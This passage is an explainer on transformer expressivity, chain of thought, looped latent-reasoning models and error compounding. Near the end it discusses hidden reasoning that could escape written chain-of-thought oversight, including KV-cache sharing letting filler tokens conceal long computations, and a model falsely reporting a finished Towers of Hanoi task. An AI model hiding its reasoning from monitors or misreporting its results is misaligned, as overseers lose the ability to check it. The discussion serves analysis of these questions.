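A single pass of fixed depth probably cannot follow arbitrarily many swaps in the shell game with five cups. Suppose the prompt lists the eight swaps from the earlier example and the model writes down the order of the cups after each one, using one token per order. The first two orders are CBADE and CBEDA, and the eighth is BACED. To produce the third, a pass counts the orders already written to find the next swap in the prompt, then exchanges the second and fourth cups of CBEDA to get CDEBA. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. The thousandth order takes no more layers than the third, so the same network can follow a thousand swaps by writing a longer text.

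The latest order contains everything the model needs to know about the cups. A Turing machine is harder to imitate, because it can return to a symbol it wrote long ago. Take the earlier machine that adds one to a binary number, but let it start again after each addition, so that it counts upwards. It has two states, carrying and returning. When carrying, if it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1, moves right and switches to returning. When returning, it moves right without changing anything until it reaches the blank after the last digit, then moves left and switches to carrying. Suppose the number is 1011 and the head starts on the fourth digit.

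| Token | State | Square | Reads | Writes | Moves | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carrying | 4 | 1 | 0 | left | 1010 |
| 2 | carrying | 3 | 1 | 0 | left | 1000 |
| 3 | carrying | 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 1100 |
| 4 | returning | 3 | 0 | 0 | right | 1100 |
| 5 | returning | 4 | 0 | 0 | right | 1100 |
| 6 | returning | 5 | blank | blank | left | 1100 |
| 7 | carrying | 4 | 0 | 1 | right | 1101 |

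The model writes one token for each row, and the token records only the symbol written, the move and the next state. Three symbols, two moves and two states make 12 possible tokens. The model never writes out the tape, so the pass that produces the fourth token has to reconstruct the part it needs. It takes the state, "returning", from the third token. It finds the head by adding the moves to the starting square, which gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 1, or square 3. Then it looks for the latest token that wrote to square 3. That is the second token, which wrote a 0, so the 1 in the prompt is out of date. With the state and the symbol, the pass can apply the matching rule.

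Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine with one token for each of the machine's steps. One obstacle was that attention computes averages, not totals, so the same square on the machine's tape can get different values in different passes. If one pass divides by 2 and another by 4, square 3 appears as 3/2 and then as 3/4. They solved this with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers already contain. The network also divides the number 1 by 2 and by 4, which gives the pairs (3/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4). Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical once the network scales them to the same length. Pairs for different squares point in different directions, so attention can pick out the tokens that wrote to square 3.

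### How far does a given number of tokens go?

The first results of this kind concerned particular problems. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Guhao Feng and colleagues with showing in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one. According to Yuan and colleagues, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2024, that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any Boolean circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. The model can work through the gates one at a time, so simulating a deeper circuit does not require a deeper network.

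Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a transformer gains as the number of tokens grows with the length n of the input.

| Tokens written | For n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | At most, problems that need only enough memory to keep track of a few positions in the input |
| About n | 1,000 | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the five cups |
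| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | – | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of intermediate tokens hardly helps, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which it would. The proofs of what transformers can do assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives none to the rest, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. Finally, they require a slightly more flexible form of layer normalisation, and positions that attend to earlier tokens but not to themselves. The upper limits in the table hold with or without these design changes, but several of the claims that transformers in one row can solve more problems than those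 in another depend on standard conjectures.

A transformer that writes out a polynomial number of intermediate tokens still cannot solve a problem that no ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. If it writes t tokens on an input of length n, a Turing machine can reproduce its work in roughly t² + n² steps. The step count is quadratic because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal add that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

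Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers allowed to write about r(n)^1.01 tokens can solve some problem that they cannot solve with about r(n), where r(n) is at least the input length n. The same holds for any other exponent above 1. The proof starts from a weaker result, that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t, which follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds and the classical time-hierarchy theorem. It then assumes that a small increase in the exponent makes no difference. Adding blank symbols to the input shows that the next small increase would make no difference either, and so on up to t⁹, which contradicts the weaker result.

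Such a limit on intermediate steps therefore prevents a model from solving some solvable problems, much as a fixed number of layers does, but an operator can raise the step limit without changing the network.

### From polynomial time to any computation

With no limit on the number of tokens, an idealised transformer is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved an early version of this in 2019 for a transformer with a separate encoder for the input, unusual position encodings, "hard" attention that puts all its weight on the best match, and numbers of arbitrary precision. Precision matters because a network that identifies position i by a fraction such as 1/i needs more digits to distinguish neighbouring positions as the text gets longer. Later papers disagree about how much precision the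 construction needs, and some list it as needing only a logarithmic number of bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that hard attention is still enough for Turing-completeness in a decoder, the type of transformer behind chatbots.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem allows a different transformer for each problem, with the rules of the relevant Turing machine built into its weights. A general problem-solver has to handle many problems with the same weights. According to Yuan and colleagues, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single decoder of fixed size can carry out any computation if the prompt contains a suitable program. The number of tokens it writes is proportional to the computation's running time, up to small factors. Such a decoder is closer to an ordinary computer, which runs different programs on the same processor.

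### What if the precision is fixed?

Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, as in their theorem about single passes, but the length now includes the tokens the model has written. A real model's precision is fixed. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such theorems describe a family of transformers, one for each length, much like a family of circuits, and so do not establish that any one model is Turing-complete. That is correct in the strict sense of the term. The theorems are still informative about real models, because a precision that is sufficient for a million tokens is also sufficient for every shorter text.

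The difference matters once inputs can have any length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no fixed transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, and so on all have different answers. At fixed precision, the position encodings eventually repeat, and rounding turns very small attention weights into zeros. The network then loses the information that separates very long sums, so it cannot answer them all correctly.

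Qiao and colleagues also considered infinite precision. Suppose someone changes one token of a text of n tokens, other than the last. In a network with L layers, they proved that the output changes by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the network. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, because attention spreads its weight over more and more tokens. But changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. If the model must prefer each correct token to its rivals by some fixed margin, it will therefore fail on sufficiently long sums. A model that always takes the most probable token needs no such margin, and this proof does not apply to it.

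For two layers and a million tokens, the fraction in the formula is about 0.000014. For GPT-3's 96 layers, it falls below 1 only when the text is longer than about 10^265 tokens, so the formula gives no useful limit for a model that deep at any realistic length. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with infinite precision would be Turing-complete if there were no conditions on its confidence or training.

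Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) instead counted the texts that at least one prompt could elicit, in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next token. There are 50,000^10 prompts of ten tokens and 50,000^11 possible replies of eleven tokens, so ten-token prompts can elicit at most one in 50,000 of those replies. Meyer and colleagues allowed more powerful prompts, made of lists of numbers that need not correspond to tokens. They proved that, for a fixed prompt length, the share of texts these prompts can elicit falls exponentially with text length beyond some threshold, and that this threshold is at most proportional to the prompt length.

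They tested this by searching for up to five such lists that would make a model produce a given text exactly. The search usually succeeded for texts up to a certain length and almost always failed beyond it. That length grew in proportion to the number of lists. For seven models, the best version of the theoretical limit was about 4.6 to 10.8 times the measured limit.

This limit on short prompts is not evidence against generality, because no deterministic program can print more different outputs than it has different inputs. A problem-solver also doesn't need to be able to produce most texts, as long as it can produce the right answers.

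A second, more damaging theorem in the same paper puts a finite limit on the number of different outputs, even when the prompt can have any length. A Turing machine has no such limit, since it can copy any text it receives. The theorem assumes that a transformer can distinguish only a finite number of overall mixtures of token representations. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not obvious, but show that a weaker one could replace it. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers would not have a fixed limit on these mixtures, because their precision grows with the length of the text.

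To illustrate the second theorem, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 characters and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent on short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed from model to model. The theorem may explain this drop, or the models may have learned a way of copying that works only for lengths close to those in training.

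### What if the context window is fixed?

Most of the positive theorems also assume that every token can attend to the whole input and to everything written since, so the context window must grow with the running time. In 2025, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang avoided part of this requirement with a transformer whose size and precision stay constant and only the window grows. Cui and colleagues compare the assumptions behind these results.

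| Result | What the window must hold | Bits needed to represent a token |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | The input and everything written | Unlimited |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | The input and everything written | Growing with the logarithm of the text's length |
| Li and Wang | As much as the computation needs to remember | Constant |
| A real model | A fixed number of tokens | Constant |

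Li and Wang's condition is much easier to meet when a computation is long but needs little memory. Counting through every 20-digit binary number takes over a million additions but only about 20 squares of tape.

A transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision is not Turing-complete on its own. GPT-3's window, for example, can hold any one of about 10^9,623 different texts. If the model always picks the most probable token, the same text in the window always leads to the same continuation. So if it relies on the window alone and receives no new input, it must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps.

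This is a limit on memory, and ordinary computers have one too. GPT-3's window holds about four kilobytes of information. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has roughly 10 to the power of 38 billion possible states, which is still a finite number, so it is not strictly Turing-complete either. It still counts as a general-purpose computer because people can attach more storage. A separate program can likewise extend a transformer's memory by storing older text outside the window.

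How well this works depends on the program that manages the text. Cui and colleagues examined several methods of managing it while keeping the transformer fixed. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. A system that handles long inputs only by summarising has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical. By the time it reads the second text, it has only a short summary of the first. This limit applies to summarising alone, and the coding assistants can also read files and run commands.

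Another method treats the text as a queue. The model reads a few tokens at the front, the program removes the first of them, and the model's new token goes to the back. Because one token leaves for each one that arrives, the queue never gets longer than the input. Cui and colleagues proved that such a system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, and that a window of two tokens is enough. If the system may add two tokens at a time, the queue can grow. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that a system with such a queue, given suitable rules for what to add, can carry out any computation.

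Schuurmans had already studied a third method in 2023, in which an existing language model can read from and write to an external memory. According to Cui and colleagues, he tested the model on each single-step operation of a Turing-complete language and found that it could perform them all. Such a test is possible because the language has a finite number of these operations. Unlike the other constructions, this one used the weights of a trained language model, but Schuurmans did not prove how the network performs the operations.

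The strict version of the fixed-time argument therefore fails for a transformer whose memory can grow, even though its computation per token stays fixed.

### What do tools add?

Cui and colleagues point out that if a model can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model's own abilities, because Python is Turing-complete. To apply SHA-1 five hundred times, the model only has to write a few lines of code, which an ordinary processor then runs. A critic could reasonably attribute this generality to Python. The model still has to turn the problem into a correct program, and Python's Turing-completeness doesn't guarantee that it will.

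Qiao and colleagues wanted a result that depends less on the tool. In their agent, one transformer determines whether to continue, another carries out a step, and simple programs search and edit a stored text. For example, after the counting machine's third step, the tape reads 1100 and the head is on the third square. The stored text is then 11R00, with R (for "returning") placed before the head's square. A search program cuts out 1R0, the second transformer outputs 10R, and an editing program inserts this in its place to give 110R0. The second transformer only ever receives a few symbols, so it needs no more precision for a long tape than for a short one.

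They proved that an agent of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, using one cycle for each step and transformers of finite precision. However, a transformer must read the whole memory to decide whether to stop, so the proof still requires a growing window, though not growing precision.

They also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. The single model could write out its reasoning but had to finish in one reply. In the agent, one call to the model chose the next operation, another call worked it out, and a program put the result back into the expression. The program did no arithmetic and did not choose operations. With 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher than the single model's by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did worse, because each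 extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

Across all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 per cent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but replies that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. Expressions of 30 operations are far too short to test a theorem about unlimited length, so the experiment is better evidence that these models work more accurately when they handle one small step at a time and a program keeps the record.

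### Can a model learn to do it?

The positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist, and in most cases the theorists worked them out by hand. In a real model, training has to find them from a finite set of examples. Qiao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training has no chance of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length. The conditions include that training behaves like a random draw from a continuous range of weights and that each input has only a small number of acceptable chains of thought.

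The right weights can exist even if the probability of getting them is zero, just as a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board. The theorem also idealises weights as varying over a continuous range, whereas a computer stores each one with a limited number of bits. And it requires correct answers at every length, so a trained model might still be reliable at all the lengths anyone uses.

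Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which methods a transformer can learn from short chains of thought and then apply to longer ones. They assumed an idealised learner that fits its training examples perfectly and prefers simple solutions. They proved that, with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, this learner is guaranteed to extend a method to longer inputs only for problems in TC0. A single pass can already solve these problems in principle, so a chain of thought adds no theoretical power under this requirement.

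The counting machine has both features that cause the difficulty. First, the model has to find the tokens that belong to a particular square, wherever they are in the text. Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving each square its own token as a name, which they call a signpost. Second, it has to find the most recent of those tokens. By the end of the seventh step, the machine has written to square 4 three times, and only the last write shows what the square now contains. They solve this by recording changes. Square 4 started as 1, then changed once from 1 to 0 and once from 0 to 1, so it must be 1 again. The model only has to count the two kinds of change and can ignore their order.

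Kraus and colleagues proved that, with these two devices, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine and extend the method to longer runs. For a given machine, the length of the chain of thought is at most a constant multiple of the running time plus the input length. The proof needs an unlimited supply of signposts, but a model with a fixed window needs only about half as many as the window has tokens.

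They then trained small transformers, with 25 million parameters, on inputs of length up to 30 and tested them on inputs up to twice as long. On parity, models that recorded changes remained accurate at twice the training length, while models with an ordinary chain of thought failed. On the five-cups task of rearranging five objects, models with signposts performed well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved performance further. Existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters also generally did better on this task when the worked examples in the prompt used numbers as signposts.

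Doubling the length falls far short of handling any length, and Kraus and colleagues say it is still unclear how ordinary training could achieve that reliably. The method is also hard to apply outside such puzzles, because most real problems have no obvious equivalent of a Turing machine's numbered squares, whose changes a model can record.

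## Can a transformer be built to think for longer without writing?

A model that writes out its steps has to turn every intermediate result into tokens before it can process that result again from the first layer. Engineers can avoid this by changing the architecture to reuse layers, which both attention and the feed-forward step allow. Several released models send their internal lists of numbers through the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the extra steps take place inside the network instead of in text.

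### Running the same layers again

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters released in July 2026, has 22 layers. Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that the text first passes through these layers in the usual way. The network then sends the resulting lists through the same layers again, and only the second result becomes a prediction. This makes the chain 44 layers long, though the computer stores the weights of only 22.

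The second pass through the layers produces a different result from the first because it starts from different numbers. This could help with two-hop questions, where a model often finds the first fact too late for its earlier layers to use it. A loop runs those layers again after the model has found that fact.

Other designs repeat only the middle of the network. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model has a depth of eight.

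### Learning when to stop

With a preset number of loops, an easy token still gets as many steps as a hard one. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, in which the network learns when to stop. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied it to a single transformer layer that runs repeatedly. After each loop, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability. The model adds up each position's probabilities across loops and stops working on that position when the sum passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, a position with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 stops after two loops, and one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 stops after three. The model also has a maximum number of loops.

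Training must also encourage the network to stop early. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the Universal Transformer's training includes a "ponder cost", a penalty for using more steps. The size of the penalty must be chosen carefully, because a high one discourages useful thinking and a low one lets the model use every available loop.

Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, instead trains a small router to choose which tokens get another pass. The router uses each token's internal list, which contains information about the context, so the same word may get one pass in one sentence and three in another. According to Raschka, an ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested, but the looped design caught up in larger models and often did better for the same training compute.

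A learned stopping rule doesn't always reduce computation. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, and a trained gate selects which pass supplies the output. But the released software appears to complete all four passes before applying the gate's selection.

### A model trained for many different depths

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a model that lets users set the number of loops after it has been trained. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens.

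Two features of the training make this possible, and *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes how a later project adopted them. Each training step uses a random number of loops, so the same weights have to work at many depths. Every loop also receives the original input along with the previous loop's result. Without this, the network could gradually lose information about the question.

According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Huginn averaged 32 loops in training and ran at most 64 in tests. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn's results on reasoning tests improve with up to 50 loops, at which point it uses about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. Huginn needs no special examples of reasoning, and the extra loops take up no room in the context window. Geiping and colleagues found that its internal numbers settle sooner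 for some inputs than for others, which could serve as a signal to stop looping. They call the model a proof of concept because they trained only one at this scale.

For such a model, the second premise of the fixed-time argument does not hold even for a single token. An operator can double the depth without changing any weights, although the model may not make good use of the added depth.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, both from 2025, are small recursive models that apply the same idea to puzzles. They repeatedly refine an internal state, and researchers have tested them on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites them as evidence that recurrence can help with hard reasoning when training data are scarce. But a good puzzle score doesn't show how much the loop contributed. Measuring that requires an ablation, in which researchers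 remove the loop and retrain the model with the same data and the same amount of computation. Success on one family of puzzles is also weak evidence about general problem-solving.

### How many loops does a problem need?

If the number of loops is fixed, the theorem about constant depth still applies. A network of 44 separate layers can compute anything that a network running 22 layers twice can, so a single pass stays within TC0. The theoretical limit changes only if the number of loops can grow with the length of the input.

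The depth can grow slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that depth proportional to log n is enough to track five cups through n swaps, which a fixed-depth transformer cannot do if the usual conjecture holds. The tree method uses the same table in every round, so a transformer can reuse one set of weights, looping once per round.

The same depth is enough to decide whether a route exists between two points on a map. The first round can record which junctions are one street apart, the second can find all routes of up to two streets, the third all routes of up to four, and so on. On a map with a thousand junctions, about ten doublings cover every route that doesn't visit a junction twice.

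Writing roughly log n tokens, by contrast, hardly helps a transformer, because each token carries one small result, whereas a loop updates the lists at every position at once. Loops are therefore much more efficient for problems that split into parallel parts.

Repeated hashing has no known split of this kind, so the number of loops would have to grow in proportion to the number of hashes. Loops also add no memory. With a fixed text and fixed precision, a looped model must eventually stop changing or start repeating earlier states, much like a model with a fixed window. It would still need text or some other form of storage to solve a problem that requires more and more memory.

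### Why pause tokens are not extra loops

Pause tokens, such as the rows of dots that helped DeepSeek V3 with equations, make the computation wider and not deeper.

London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved which problems a transformer can solve with this extra width. In their construction, each gate and each wire of a circuit has its own pause token. One transformer layer copies the gates' values to the wires, and the next combines the incoming values at each gate, so two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. With enough pause tokens and precision that grows logarithmically with input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0. With constant precision, it can solve exactly those in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates.

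Without pause tokens, a constant-precision transformer can solve only some of the problems in AC0, because it has too few positions to do all the work in parallel. However, London and Kanade also proved that for any number of layers, some problems need a deeper network, even if the shallower one has any polynomial number of pause tokens. In their experiment, two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens but apparently could not learn it without them. The tokens therefore helped with training on a problem that is already in TC0.

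In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation based on nested conditions such as "there is a number for which there is another number such that …". Separate dots can check separate combinations at the same time. If the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to 100, for example, each dot could check one pair.

In continuous chain of thought, the network feeds its final list of numbers back in as the next input, without first choosing a token. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so depth grows with the number of steps. The list can also carry far more information than a token.

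### Mixing attention with recurrence

A hybrid model gets its extra depth from the length of the text. Some of its layers use attention, while others carry a state from one token to the next. In Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues used three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Each recurrent layer keeps a table of numbers, S, and updates it at every token:

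S_new = S_old × α(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The layer uses the current token to compute the lists k and v, as well as α and β, which lie between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying a table by it leaves the table unchanged.

This update can perform a cup swap. Suppose one row of S contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for cups A to E, and the next token is an instruction to swap places 1 and 3. If k is (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) divided by √2, v is zero, and α and β are practically 1, the row becomes 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, which stands for CBADE. The next swap acts on this new row, so one layer can track the cups for as long as the text continues.

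The factor of 2 is necessary because a swap reverses the difference between two entries. Without the factor, the update can erase that difference but cannot reverse it. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, which are also hybrids, use a version of the layer without this factor.

The recurrent table has a fixed size, so it is poor at copying or recalling a long text. The attention layers make up for this. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve some problems in evaluating computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They also compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a very similar model without recurrent layers. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. When both models used the same method for long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid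 did slightly worse on a few other tests. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so the MMLU result doesn't show that state tracking caused the improvement.

These recurrent layers are easy to train in parallel because each update is linear. A computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as in the tree method for cups, so the depth grows only as log n. Because their updates can be combined this way, the layers do not provide an arbitrarily long chain of unrelated steps. They also advance only when another token arrives, so a hybrid that has finished reading a question cannot use them to keep thinking unless it writes, is given filler tokens or loops.

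### What the loops cost

Loops run one after another, so more loops mean slower answers. They also need more memory, because the second pass produces different keys and values from the first even though it uses the same weights. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set of keys and values between both passes. This halved the memory required, but the model performed worse.

Training also takes a lot of computation, because the computer must run every loop and then work backwards through all of them to adjust the weights. *Solve the Loop* cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. It also describes such models as fragile and hard to optimise.

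*DeepLoop* attributes part of the difficulty to the loops' shared weights. If four loops each contribute the same change to a weight, training adds the four changes together, and the combined change then acts in all four loops. The effect on the output can therefore be 16 times that of one change in one layer. Four separate layers with one such change each would produce only four times the effect. Most of this extra effect disappears if the loops contribute unrelated changes.

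More loops also bring diminishing returns. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved results too little to justify the extra computation. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because repeating a layer only applies the same knowledge again, while a new layer gives the network room for more. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models behave unreliably when users add loops after training.

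Looping also uses computation that could go to written reasoning. A model that runs its whole network twice for each token can write only about half as many tokens with the same computation. Existing models have learned from a great deal of human reasoning in text, but there is no comparable supply of examples of latent reasoning.

### Do any leading models loop?

Some developers say their released models loop. In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) quotes two announcements from November 2026. Thinking Machines Lab says its Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, and the Chinese company Z.ai calls GLM-5.4 its first looped model.

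GLM-5.4 is the largest of the openly looped models described here, with 750 billion parameters. Inc. Russia reports that it runs 28 layers of an existing base model twice, after further training to adapt them. Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better, but adapting an existing one kept Z.ai's costs moderate. In Z.ai's own tests, looping helped most with mathematics, science and long texts, and the model used 10 to 14 per cent fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks. Using fewer tokens would save computation overall only if the second pass added less than about 11 to 16 per cent to the computation per token, though better answers might justify using more.

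Z.ai says the model is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that Z.ai's announcement gives no benchmark scores for the model itself, so outsiders cannot use the announcement to check this claim. Z.ai is still studying how to give harder tasks more loops.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, uses recurrent depth. In September *The Information* reported that part of the model does. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers looping highly likely but says that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the depth of Astra's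 computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which could be true of a looped network or of an ordinary one with more layers. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data.

Pachocki's statement also leaves open how Astra stores its keys and values. In a looped transformer, unlike an ordinary one, stored results can lengthen the chain of computation from one token to the next. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a memory-saving option in Huginn that makes this possible. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has room to store the results of only five. The sixth loop then overwrites the results of the first, so the next token's first loop builds on the results of the previous token's sixth. Each token can add about five loops to the chain, so a thousand tokens of filler could hide a computation about 5,000 loops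 long.

That post reports an informal test of Astra on long sequences of simple calculations, with no written reasoning allowed. The sequences Astra could complete half the time were about four times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about three times as long on versions designed to prevent shortcuts. The test doesn't show why Astra did better. Trained models often use their layers poorly, so better training could explain some or all of the improvement.

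There is even less evidence that other leading models use the technique. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed it, which does not show that they use it. *OpenMythos* is a looped model that volunteers wrote as a guess at the design of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to its notice, it is based only on public research and speculation.

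## Do long chains of thought stay on track?

Each extra step is another chance for a model to make a mistake, whether it writes out its steps or loops internally. The practical version of the fixed-time argument therefore depends on how quickly mistakes accumulate and whether anything corrects them.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun has used a short calculation to argue against language models. Suppose that a model makes a mistake with probability e at every step. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and all of n steps with probability

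P(n) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate e is 1 per cent, the model completes ten steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time, 69 steps half the time, and 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. The chain length at which the model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/e, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent raises it to about 693 steps. But for any error rate above zero, the chance of success approaches zero as the chain gets longer. LeCun concluded on a 2023 slide that language models that generate text one token at a time are "doomed".

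A defender of LeCun, quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, adds that halving the error rate would be an outstanding achievement but would only double the length of text that a model can get right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on single steps can complete chains ten times as long, so progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly.

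Both conclusions assume that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent of one another, and that no error is repaired once made. Miranda (2026) sets out these assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on Stanford's computer science website. Miranda accepts the algebra and proposes an experiment to test whether the assumptions hold for models that work with a checking program. The post reports no measurements, so it leaves that question open.

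The share of long chains that contain no mistakes depends heavily on whether the mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose a model takes 100 steps in each of 100 runs and makes 100 mistakes in total, an error rate of 1 per cent. If the mistakes are spread at random, about 37 runs contain none. If the model misreads the problem in one run and makes all its mistakes there, the other 99 runs contain none.

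Recovery changes the outcome even more. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that can go off track and has some chance of returning. If it has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step while on track, and a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step while off track, then in the long run it is on track about 91 per cent of the time (0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)). That long-run share does not fall as the chain gets longer.

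A model can reach a wrong answer in its chain of thought, then detect the error and correct it. A commenter under *Contra LeCun* thinks this settles the matter. It does refute the claim that errors are always permanent, but it doesn't show how often models recover, and sometimes they don't. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted the Towers of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and continued with invalid moves for 40 more steps. At move 63 it reported that all the discs had reached the target peg.

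### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

The error rate may rise as a text gets longer, because a language model first learns from text that people wrote, and its own mistakes can produce text unlike that. If it wrongly writes in a chess analysis that the queen was captured, it has to continue from a statement that a chess book would not contain, and it tends to treat the statement as true. The same defender of LeCun argued that fixing this would require a collection of models' mistakes, with corrections, many times larger than the internet.

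Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect with a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The error rate per turn also rose as the runs went on.

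To find out why, the team replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the earlier turns contained no mistakes, small models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy to some extent. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters. But accuracy fell as the team inserted more mistakes, even in larger models.

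Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for producing the most likely continuation of a text. The software also removes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn mostly from scratch. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models too.

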